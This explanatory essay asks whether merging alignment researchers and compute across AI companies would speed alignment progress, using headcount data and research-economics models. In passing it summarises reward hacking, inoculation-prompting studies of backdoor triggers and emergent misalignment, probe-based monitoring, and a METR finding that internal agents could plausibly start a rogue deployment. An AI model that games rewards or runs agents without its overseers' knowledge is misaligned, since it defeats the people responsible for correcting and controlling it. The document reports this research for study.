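# Would pooling alignment researchers and compute in one organization speed up alignment research?

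## What would be pooled, and how is alignment research spread today?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. It is needed because developers train language models rather than programming their behavior directly. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on some measure. That measure never quite matches what the developer wants, so a model can learn to score well without doing the intended task.

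Alignment researchers and the computing power ("compute") they use for experiments are spread across competing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as government institutes, universities, nonprofits and startups. Access to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, is uneven because the companies that own them decide who can examine their internals. Several people have proposed pooling some or all of this, often under the name "CERN for AI," after the European physics laboratory. How much that would help depends partly on the research itself, since some alignment work needs a data center and some is theoretical and needs little compute.

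### Four kinds of alignment work

Research on training methods is the part of the field closest to ordinary product development. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Its weakness is reward hacking, where the model finds answers that earn a high rating without being good. Researchers in a related area, scalable oversight, look for ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for human raters to check, for example by having AI systems criticize one another's answers. To run these kinds of experiments, researchers must be able to change a model's weights and have enough compute to retrain it. A small team can do this with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone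 can download, but only the owner of a frontier model can test whether the results carry over to it.

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings. One common technique records the activity inside the model as it processes a huge number of text passages, then trains another network to break that activity into separate features, which might represent things like a city or flattery. This work requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity as well as its inputs and outputs. In *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about the troubles of AI companies' safety teams, Miao (2026) says interpretability's main weakness is how much compute it needs. That is a fair criticism for the largest models, but a graduate student with a few chips can do useful work on small ones.

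To evaluate a model, researchers set it tasks, watch what it does, and try to provoke it into misbehaving, which is called red-teaming. Much of this needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs, though testers learn more if they can work on a version without safety filters or one the company hasn't released yet. Skilled people are the scarce resource for this work. Miao notes that red-teaming relies on human labor and that it is still hard to cover everything a model might do.

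Theorists study questions that experiments on current models cannot settle, such as under what conditions a goal-seeking system would let its operators switch it off, and what it would take to prove that a system has a safety property instead of observing it in tests. They need colleagues and time, but very little compute and often no model.

Pooling compute would therefore help considerably with training methods and interpretability on large models, less with evaluation, and hardly at all with theory. Pooling researchers would affect all four kinds of work, which all draw on the same small supply of people.

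### Three forms of pooling, one label

In a merger, several frontier developers become a single project, and their alignment teams combine along with everything else. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for merging frontier AI efforts into one secure and transparent project.

A separate safety institute would leave the companies as they are. It would employ its own alignment researchers and have an agreement with the companies to study their models.

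With shared compute, a public body or consortium runs the machines and allots time on them to independent teams, and researchers stay with their current employers. In *Compute for Good*, Bas and Acelas (2024) examined this option for Europe, where the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a public-private consortium, already pools supercomputers.

People have used the name "CERN for AI" for three very different arrangements. A merger puts people, compute and models under one management. An institute brings people together but borrows the models, and a shared computing center pools only machines.

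CERN was founded in 1954 to pool expertise and resources for fundamental research on a scale that no single country could afford, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed an AI counterpart in 2017, and in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance* he favors one devoted to safety. The idea entered European politics on July 18, 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, included it in her political guidelines, according to *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. CFG's own plan, *Building CERN for AI*, calls for a new public laboratory that would build trustworthy AI at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The laboratory would bring together European talent and machines without absorbing any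 existing frontier developer, so it would add one more employer of alignment researchers to an already long list.

By then the label had come loose from any particular design. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank that works on international AI policy, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used it. Some wanted a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs. Others had in mind an international institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, or a joint project to build frontier models. A panel in Geneva, announced in GCSP's *CERN for AI*, had to begin by asking whether the goal was a central facility, a distributed network or a funding mechanism. (GCSP is the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.)

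Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that none of the Commission's initiatives follows the CERN model. It relies on a list that a European confederation of AI laboratories drew up of six attributes behind CERN's success. CERN rests on an international treaty, takes only public money, and has a scientific and a political delegate from each member country in its governance. A merger of American companies would hardly meet that strict standard either.

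The meaning of "a CERN for AI" has still kept changing. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told an interviewer at Davos that he had long dreamed of the companies collaborating "in a scientific way" as they approached human-level AI. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reprints the reply, labels it "A CERN for AI." Eight months later Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, used the phrase for a shared response by scientists to AI systems that now solve famous mathematical problems. So someone who supports "a CERN for AI" doesn't necessarily support a merger, and may never have considered one.

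### Where the researchers are now

*Building Big Science from the Bottom Up*, an essay on how AI safety might become more like fields such as particle physics, describes technical AI safety work as split among large AI labs, smaller research organizations and independent researchers, with no shared infrastructure like CERN's. Three attempts to measure the field have appeared since 2025. All of them count "AI safety," which is broader than alignment research and can also include security, misuse and policy.

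The estimate with the widest scope is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). It lists organizations by name and estimates how many full-time equivalents each one employs. The total was about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in the equivalent estimate for 2022. Each organization's figure is what McAleese calls "an intuitive guess," based on its staff page, LinkedIn and recent output.

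More than half of the active organizations on the technical list have five people or fewer. The biggest single employer is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people. Anthropic has 40, the evaluation nonprofit METR 31, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Sorting the list by type of employer puts roughly 90 of the 604 active researchers at frontier developers (counting Meta), 50 in governments, 130 in university groups and 330 in nonprofits and startups. Evaluation organizations employ about 100 people, interpretability organizations about 120 and groups devoted to theory about a dozen. However, McAleese gives each organization only one label, so all of Anthropic counts as interpretability.

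These numbers are probably too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another, commenting on a copy of McAleese's post, thought that dozens of organizations were missing. A third noticed that the new dataset had raised the figures for all past years, and inferred that the current total might be 50% to 100% higher than estimated, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese thought this was a good observation but attributed part of the increase to the new model, which inflates the early years by giving every organization its present size from the day it was founded.

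Even the high figure is small compared with CERN. In the discussion under the post, McAleese used ChatGPT to estimate the size of some large scientific projects, and put CERN and its main collider at about 3,000 researchers on site. An organization with every technical safety researcher on McAleese's list would be about a fifth of that size.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) offers what she calls a rough estimate of how the leading companies staff their safety work. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. The numbers range from about 200 people at OpenAI to a reported two or three at xAI.

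A few months of hiring cannot explain the gap between 200 people at OpenAI and McAleese's 15, so most of it must come from different definitions. McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that this could miss many staff who do such work part of the time. Olson's method is not public, and Mentat points out that alignment research, red-teaming, trust-and-safety work and policy are different jobs, any of which a company might count as safety. A moderator who removes abusive content is doing safety work in that sense, though few people would call it alignment research.

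A merger of the frontier developers would bring together the alignment researchers who already work there. By McAleese's figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have 85 of the field's 604 technical researchers, about 14%. If Olson's count of 373 replaces the 85 and McAleese's figures for everyone else stay the same, the share rises to 42%. The true share could be outside that range if McAleese missed many people elsewhere, and the two counts come from different years. On either calculation, a merger would include a minority of the field's researchers, though that minority has the best access to models and compute.

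The third attempt measures what companies publish instead of whom they employ. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. Finke estimated that the share concerning safety had risen over time at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

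That last finding deserves little weight. Readers of the Finke post pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its alignment research on a separate blog, which the program had never visited, and Finke agreed to fix this in a new version. More seriously, companies seldom publish the research that makes their frontier models more capable, so the safety share of their published work can rise or fall without anyone changing what they work on. DeepMind also publishes a lot of general science, which lowers its share for reasons unrelated to alignment. Finke described the exercise as an accurate measurement of a variable whose connection to the one that matters is doubtful.

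None of the three counts covers compute, and they all go out of date quickly because senior people keep changing jobs. Miao reports that Johannes Heidecke, who left OpenAI in July 2026, was the sixth senior safety leader to do so within two years. Some pooling of researchers already happens through the job market. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, went to Anthropic and built a new alignment team there. Andrea Vallone later also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

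### What the comparison has to hold fixed

The question is which arrangement would produce the most usable progress from the same alignment researchers and compute: the current spread across organizations, a merger, a separate institute, or shared compute for independent teams. Progress is usable if it gives developers of frontier models a method that works on those models, or reliable evidence that a method they were counting on does not.

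A merger might also change the total number of alignment researchers and the amount of compute they have, a separate question that people often confuse with how those resources are organized. Miao cites University of Chicago research which found that companies in a race put resources into speed ahead of safety, so a merger that ended the race could free staff and compute for alignment. But the totals might shrink if the merged organization disbanded its alignment teams, as OpenAI has done twice. OpenAI founded its superalignment team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, then created a successor, Mission Alignment, that September and broke it up in February 2026. Researchers can take their work to another company when this happens now, but they would have nowhere comparable to go if a single organization employed the whole field.

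The field's growth makes the comparison even harder. McAleese estimates that the number of technical safety researchers has been rising by 21% a year. At that rate, the field would be 46% larger after two years without any reorganization. If a merger took two years and the new organization then produced 50% more good results than its parts had before, hiring could account for nearly all of the improvement.

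## How can the gain from pooling be calculated?

Merging alignment teams could speed up progress or slow it down, depending on how research output changes with the number of researchers. Economists have a standard formula for this relationship that needs only one number besides the headcount. Nobody knows that number well, and the same value can imply that a merger would double progress or halve it, depending on how much the separate labs share and why extra researchers add less than earlier ones did.

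### The research production function

Growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicted this and proposed a modified model. Economists often write its central equation like this:

new knowledge per year = θ × N^λ × A^(1 − β)

N is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of knowledge, and θ is a constant for how productive research is in general. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much output rises when more people do research at the same time. When λ is below 1, output rises less than proportionally with the number of researchers, an effect economists call "stepping on toes."

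If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is 0.75, they produce 68% more. If it is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the headcount, so doubling output takes four times as many people.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains one way research differs from manufacturing. A second identical factory makes as many goods as the first, but a second research team might repeat the first team's work, and a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing.

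Two ways of organizing the same people start from the same knowledge and general productivity, so only N^λ differs between them. If four labs have 100 alignment researchers each and λ is 0.5, each lab alone produces √100 = 10 units of progress in a year, and a merged lab of 400 produces √400 = 20. The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. These ratios describe only the start, because a lab that made discoveries twice as fast would reach the harder problems sooner, and its lead in speed would shrink.

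### How well do economists know λ?

The value of λ is not well known. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set λ at 1 for their main results and at 3/4 for a check, and wrote that there was "no consensus on what value of λ one should use." This uncertainty mattered little for their question, whether research productivity falls over time, because the decline they found was too steep for any plausible λ to overturn. For example, keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The gain from a merger, however, depends directly on λ.

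The main difficulty is telling apart two causes that can have the same effect on the data. If the number of researchers keeps growing but progress doesn't speed up, the researchers may be getting in one another's way (a low λ), or the remaining ideas may be harder to find (a high β). In the long run, knowledge grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers, so growth data are enough to estimate the ratio λ/β but not λ or β separately.

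Calculating the gain from pooling requires λ itself, not just the ratio of λ to β. The ratio is enough for some purposes, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study whether AI that speeds up AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, relies on an estimate that the ratio is about 1.25 for software. With an assumed λ of 0.4, this gives a β of 0.32, but a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.6 would fit the ratio equally well. The first λ implies that a merged lab produces 1.74 times as much as one of our four labs, and the second implies 2.83 times. A neighboring calculation in the GATE documentation has a λ of 0.14, which implies 1.21 times.

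*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a λ of 3/4 for the whole economy, which lowers its estimate of β from 3.1 to 2.4, but says λ is hard to separate from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined published estimates of λ and got a much lower average, around 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias. Their average is higher among studies that measure research by labor, the closest measure to a headcount of alignment researchers. Bloom and colleagues mention a 1993 paper by Kremer that considers a λ above 1, because researchers in a network can make one another more productive. In that case, a merged lab would produce more than its parts did separately, even if they had shared everything.

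None of these estimates comes from alignment research, and producing one would be hard. Progress in AI capabilities research can be measured by the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Alignment research has no equivalent measure, and even its headcount is uncertain, since counts of OpenAI's safety staff conflict. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish staff numbers by seniority and role, and spending on experiments by domain. Such figures would help if companies reported alignment separately.

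Estimates for capabilities research also rest on weak evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes an attempt to measure returns in language models that had to use the number of published papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a commenter objected that the estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labor had no justification. Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

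A merger may face a lower λ than gradual growth would. Bloom and colleagues point out that doubling research within a single year could lead to more duplication, and more hiring of less talented people, than doubling it slowly. A merger would take an organization from 100 researchers to 400 very quickly, but it wouldn't hire anyone new, so the point about talent doesn't apply. The example uses a λ of 0.5 only because it is a convenient middle value.

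### Problems of unknown difficulty

Returns can also diminish for a reason unrelated to crowding. In *Prioritising under uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) considered how to value work on a problem whose difficulty is unknown even to within a factor of ten. Examples in a written version of the argument include nuclear fusion and writing down a concrete description of human values, which is close to an early statement of the alignment problem.

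Suppose the solution will take at least x researcher-years and at most y, and that every doubling of effort between those limits is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. The chance of having solved the problem after z researcher-years is then:

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose a central alignment problem will take between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. A lab of 100 people then has a 33% chance of solving it within a year, a merged lab of 400 has a 53% chance, and one of 1,600 has a 73% chance. Each fourfold increase in staff adds 20 percentage points. Going from 100 people to 400 multiplies the chance by 1.6, equivalent to a λ of 0.34, while going from 400 to 1,600 multiplies it by 1.38, equivalent to a λ of 0.23. Under this model, λ falls as the effort grows.

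*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) extends the pattern to whole fields. Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, where hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Solving all the problems at one order of magnitude takes about ten times as much effort as solving those at the order below, for about the same benefit. He found that returns are roughly logarithmic whether researchers choose the best problem each time or work on all of them at once. In a simulated field of 100 problems worked on in parallel, raising total effort from 200 units to 1,000 cut the benefit of one more unit to about a quarter of its earlier value, while exactly logarithmic returns would have cut it to a fifth.

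Some evidence for the pattern comes from drug approvals and from experience curves, which track how an industry's costs fall as it produces more. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds an example from mathematics, where the number of mathematicians grew exponentially while the percentage of conjectures proved each year stayed roughly constant.

The law does not hold when one discovery is worth far more than all the others. This may well be the case in alignment, since a method that reliably worked on systems much more capable than people would be worth more than most of the field's other output. The formula for a single problem is then more suitable, and it gives a merger a 20 percentage point gain over four labs that each work on the same problem in secret.

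### Sharing, and where the crowding happens

In the earlier example of four labs and a λ of 0.5, labs that keep everything secret each have only the 10 units they found themselves. A merger gives all of them 20, so pooling doubles progress.

Now suppose that the labs share everything and that crowding happens inside organizations, where people wait for the same managers and machines and spend their time keeping one another informed. Each lab still finds 10 units, and if these are all different, everyone can use all 40. The merged lab, with 400 people, is more crowded and finds only 20, so pooling cuts progress in half.

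Crowding can also come from the whole field chasing the same ideas, and moving researchers into one organization doesn't reduce it. The 400 researchers find 20 units in total however they are organized. If separate labs share everything, each has all 20, the same as a merged lab.

Economists who use λ often have this field-wide crowding in mind. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) gives the examples of two researchers independently discovering the same improvement in inkjet printing and companies racing to be first with a more powerful chip. In its model, each firm is so small that its own returns look constant, and diminishing returns appear only across the whole industry.

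Real labs share some of their results and keep others back. If the crowding happens inside organizations, it is easy to work out how much sharing makes a merger pointless. Take k equal labs of N researchers, and let s be the spillover, the share of each lab's results that the others can use. A separate lab has its own N^λ units plus s × (k − 1) × N^λ from the others. The merged lab has (kN)^λ, which equals k^λ × N^λ. Setting the two equal and dividing by N^λ gives 1 + s(k − 1) = k^λ, so the break-even spillover is:

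s = (k^λ − 1) / (k − 1)

For four labs and a λ of 0.5, this is (2 − 1)/3, or one third. If each lab can use more than a third of what each of the others finds, the labs make more progress by staying separate. Their size makes no difference, because N cancels out.

| λ | Merged lab's output compared with one fully secret lab | Merged lab's output compared with four labs that share everything | Break-even spillover |
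|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.32 times | 0.33 times | 11% |
| 0.4 | 1.74 times | 0.44 times | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.5 times | 33% |
| 0.75 | 2.83 times | 0.71 times | 61% |
| 1 | 4 times | equal | 100% |

At a λ of 0.75, the labs would have to share about 61% of their results to match a merger, but at Sequeira and Neves's average of 0.2, only 11%. The number of labs matters less. At a λ of 0.5, two labs would have to share 41% of their results and ten labs 24%.

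When labs differ in size, each has its own break-even point. McAleese counts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. At a λ of 0.5, merging the three would leave Anthropic better off if it can now use less than 31% of the other two companies' results. OpenAI's break-even point is higher, at 45%, because a small team gains more from joining a large one.

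These break-even points apply only if crowding happens within each organization. If it happens across the whole field instead, a merged organization does as well as separate organizations that share everything, and better than ones that share less. It might do better still if its managers could spot duplicated work and reassign the people doing it.

This is why two people can agree on λ and disagree about a merger. One is thinking of separate companies duplicating one another's experiments and concludes that the companies should merge, while the other is thinking of large organizations getting less from each additional employee and concludes that they should stay apart. A λ estimated from a whole industry or country cannot resolve the disagreement, because both kinds of crowding lower it. Evidence on how individual research organizations perform as they grow would help.

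### Whose progress counts?

With four equal labs, it hardly matters which lab's progress is compared with the merged lab's. Suppose instead that the same 400 researchers are split into labs of 250, 100, 40 and 10, which keep their work in progress secret. At a λ of 0.5, these labs reach 15.8, 10, 6.3 and 3.2 units, while a merged lab would still reach 20.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two ways individual efforts can combine besides adding up. In a best-shot case, society gets only the largest contribution, which tends to happen when anyone might win one overwhelmingly important prize. In a weakest-link case, society gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain.

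Alignment is a best-shot problem if the first lab to find a solution can give it to everyone else and it works on their models too. The highest figure is then the one that matters, and a merger raises it from 15.8 to 20, a gain of 26%. Alignment is a weakest-link problem if every developer has to make its own models safe and a failure at any one of them is enough for disaster. The lowest figure is then the one that matters, and a merger raises it from 3.2 to 20, more than six times as much, but only if the weakest lab joins. Merging just the three largest labs would leave the minimum at 3.2.

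Hirshleifer also found that voluntary contributions fall further short of what society needs in best-shot cases than when contributions add up, while the shortfall is smaller in weakest-link cases. A company that expects a rival to find a general solution has a reason to leave the work to that rival. A merger would remove that reason among its members, but the benefit would come from more alignment work, which the example leaves out because it holds the amount of work fixed.

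Participants in an online discussion of an essay about centralizing AI development, by the research organization Forethought, discussed which case is the right one. One argued that a single responsible lab could change the whole situation. It might share an alignment solution that keeps working as models improve, or show by experiment that standard training produces AI systems that seek power. It might also work out safe, commercially viable practices, leaving other labs no excuse for not adopting them.

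Another participant doubted that companies would hand a valuable method to their competitors, and said that most of the safety research companies had published had no direct use in products. The skeptic also gave rough odds that each of the three achievements, if it happened, would meaningfully change catastrophic risk: 75% for the shared solution, 30% for the experimental evidence and 20% for the safe practices. The skeptic further argued that attack is easier than defense, so one misaligned system could do more harm than an aligned one could prevent. On that view, each additional project adds risk. If each of four projects had an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophic system, the combined risk would be 18.5%.

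The optimist compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a 40% chance of having solved it. If alignment is a best-shot problem, the five projects are better because a solution certainly exists. If it is a weakest-link problem, the single project is better because three of the five have no solution, while the single project has a 40% chance of having one.

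The two were partly talking about different periods. The optimist favored the best-shot view for current systems and those of the next few years, but accepted that it could reverse once AI was powerful enough to design weapons that could end civilization. In a later comment, the optimist still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. Alignment probably has elements of both cases, because a good method can serve every developer, but each developer still has to apply it correctly to its own models.

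### What the formula leaves out

N^λ counts every researcher the same. Bloom and colleagues adjust for this by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so that someone less talented and less well paid counts as less than one researcher. Pay would be a poor measure of talent in alignment, because a company may pay several times what a university or nonprofit does for similar work. If a few people have most of the good ideas, a merger's main effect might be to give those people more staff and compute, or to fill their time with management, and a headcount wouldn't measure either effect.

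The formula sets no minimum size for an experiment, although some alignment experiments need a model close to the frontier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how many of these a developer can run by dividing its research compute by the compute needed to train a frontier model, then multiplying by x, a number that reflects how far results from smaller models carry over. Suppose each of our four alignment teams has half the compute needed for one frontier training run. If nothing carries over, x is 1 and no team can run a full-scale experiment, while a merged team can run two. If researchers can extrapolate from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, x is 1,000 and each team can already run 500, so the minimum size no longer matters. The merger's advantage would also disappear if the new organization trained a frontier model that needed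 four times as much compute, because its alignment team would again have half the compute for one training run.

The formula also sets no upper limit on how fast progress can be if enough researchers are added. In Trammell's example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers help, because someone has to identify, make and test each improvement before the next round can begin. Many steps in a training run also have to wait for earlier ones. If this waiting is what holds alignment research back, the merged lab would fall short of the calculated 20 units.

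Finally, the formula leaves out the benefit of trying different approaches. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The calculation for a problem of unknown difficulty assumed that the problem was equally hard for all four labs, so after a year of secret work there was a 33% chance that they would all succeed, and otherwise they would all fail. If they followed unrelated approaches, each with its own 33% chance, at least one would succeed 80% of the time, compared with 53% for a merged lab that put everyone on one approach. Real approaches overlap, so the figure for separate labs lies between 33% and 80%. A merged lab could also reach 80% by running four unrelated approaches with 100 people each, if its managers kept funding all four.

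## How much alignment work is duplicated or secret, and would a merger end that?

The case for a merger depends heavily on how often alignment researchers at different companies repeat one another's work and how much they keep from one another, because labs that already share everything have little to gain from merging. Researchers do both, though some of the repetition is useful and there are good reasons for some of the secrecy.

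When two teams unknowingly run the same experiment, the second team mostly wastes its time. A merger could prevent this if someone in the larger organization notices the overlap. But teams also repeat experiments on purpose, to see whether a result holds on another model. This research would be just as necessary after a merger, and managers looking for savings might cut it by mistake.

Companies withhold some results, such as methods that make a model more reliable, because they might help a competitor sell a better product. Members of a merged project would no longer need to hide these results from one another, though they might still hide them from everyone else. Companies withhold other results because they are dangerous. For example, a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard would help people who want to misuse the model. A merger would let more researchers see that account, but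 it would still be unsafe to publish.

### What the companies' papers have in common

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted into eleven categories. Thirty-one (39%) were about better ways of using human feedback and 19 (24%) about interpretability. None was specifically about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or about control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.

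These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They show that the companies chose similar subjects, not that they duplicated work. The human-feedback category included AI systems that grade other AI systems, models that debate in front of a human judge, and training a model to imitate a person assisted by many copies of an earlier model. Three companies could each have worked on a different one of these without repeating an experiment.

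Delaney and colleagues also looked at what companies stood to gain from each kind of research, and named three areas they expected companies to keep neglecting. A merged company would have many of the same incentives, so it might neglect these areas too.

### The same method, built twice

Inoculation prompting is a clearer case of duplication. Developers sometimes have to train a model on flawed examples, such as programs that pass the one test supplied but fail on every other input, and the model learns the flaw along with the skill. In inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction to produce the flaw, which developers leave out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behavior, training changes the model's general behavior less.

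Two teams published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on cheating in coding tasks, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and abusive replies. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested it on hidden triggers planted in training data and on emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. At some point the teams discovered that they were testing the same idea. According to the acknowledgments in Wichers and colleagues, Daniel Tan suggested the name.

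A third paper from the same month applied the idea to reinforcement learning, although it shared three authors with the Wichers paper. Earlier in 2025, another group tried to get a similar effect by pushing a model's internal activity toward the unwanted trait during training, which is harder than adding a sentence to a prompt.

The two main papers duplicated less work than their titles suggest. Wichers and colleagues measured whether models still learned the intended skill, and found a way to choose the instruction, since those that bring out the flaw most strongly before training tend to work best. Tan and colleagues studied why the method works, and showed that the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three unrelated datasets. The teams also used mostly different models.

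A merger of the frontier developers wouldn't have prevented the overlap either. The Wichers team included people from Anthropic, but Tan's team came from the Center on Long-Term Risk (a nonprofit), two universities and the UK AI Security Institute, so it would still have been outside the merged organization. Tan's team ran its main experiments through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which lets customers train OpenAI's models further.

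Later teams deliberately retested the method and found a weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) applied it to models whose training data would otherwise have led them to identify as Hitler. With one inoculation prompt, none of the models did so in ordinary use, but they did 90% of the time when testers reused the training instruction, and often when testers paraphrased it slightly. A different inoculation prompt cut misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but some apparently harmless instructions raised the rate again, including one telling the model to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

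Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some instructions could bring the bad behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) then showed that the instructions most effective at doing so put the model in an internal state like the one the inoculation prompt produces, which makes them possible to predict. A developer who relied on the original papers alone might have trusted inoculation prompting too much, so repeating the work was worthwhile.

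In one example of overlap, the frontier developers Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag suspicious requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes defend against misuse and are not alignment research proper, but researchers can use the same technique to watch for misbehavior by the model itself.

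Probes need little extra compute because they read activity the model has already computed. The Google team compared its designs with one Anthropic published in 2025. It also adopted an arrangement Anthropic had studied, in which a language model checks only the cases where the probe is unsure. Using the language model for 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margin of error was wide. The team's main problem was that existing probes worked badly on long inputs, so it designed new ones.

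Anthropic's publications therefore saved Google some work without any merger. Google still had to train and test its own probes, because a probe fitted to one model's internal activity can't simply be reused on another model. Companies will keep repeating this work as long as they have different models. A merger would end the repetition, but only if the new organization trained a single model.

### How much could a merger save?

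Nobody has measured how much alignment research is duplicated. Papers are a poor guide because they usually leave out failed experiments, and other labs are likely to repeat failures that were never published. To measure duplication, an outsider would need a list of every company's internal projects, including the abandoned ones.

Suppose four equal labs each spend 10% of their researchers' time on the same projects. A merged lab could do these projects once instead of four times, which would free 7.5% of the combined time. If the shared projects took 30% of each lab's time, the merger would free 22.5%. Both figures are upper limits, since they treat three of the four copies as worthless and assume that finding the duplicates takes no effort. McAleese estimates that the number of technical safety researchers grows by 21% a year. At that rate, hiring adds as much researcher time as the 7.5%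 saving in about five months.

Eliminating duplicated work would justify a merger by itself only if duplication were very common. Withheld results could matter more, because a lab that doesn't know about an important result may spend a year on the wrong approach.

### What companies hold back

Outsiders can't count results they never see, so the evidence is mostly about motives for withholding them. Delaney and colleagues point out that research can make a model both safer and more capable, in which case publishing it may help competitors. Publishing may also help foreign governments, and researchers sometimes don't want to write a paper. A merger would also help with this last problem, since colleagues can explain a result to one another without writing it up.

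Interpretability results are relatively safe to publish, but some research on resisting attacks could show attackers which defenses they need to get around. Researchers may also disagree with their employer about what is safe to release. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke says some safety researchers at Google DeepMind seemed to find it harder to get permission to publish, but this is secondhand and covers only people Finke knows.

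Outsiders occasionally see both the public and private versions of a document. METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Its evaluators had a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The best account of how secrecy slows outsiders down comes from a larger METR project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have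 made it very hard to stop.

In July 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who helped run the project, described the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to work out its argument about risk in advance, then write questions whose connection to misalignment was immediately obvious. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. METR could ask, for example, whether a company's models could reason in a form other than English, and all four companies said theirs could not. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

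The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact anything they had shared, so for months only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Once the group could talk to more people, many new considerations came up. In a related exercise to test a company's defenses from the inside, only one METR employee knew the details, and spent three weeks trying not to reveal anything in meetings with a manager.

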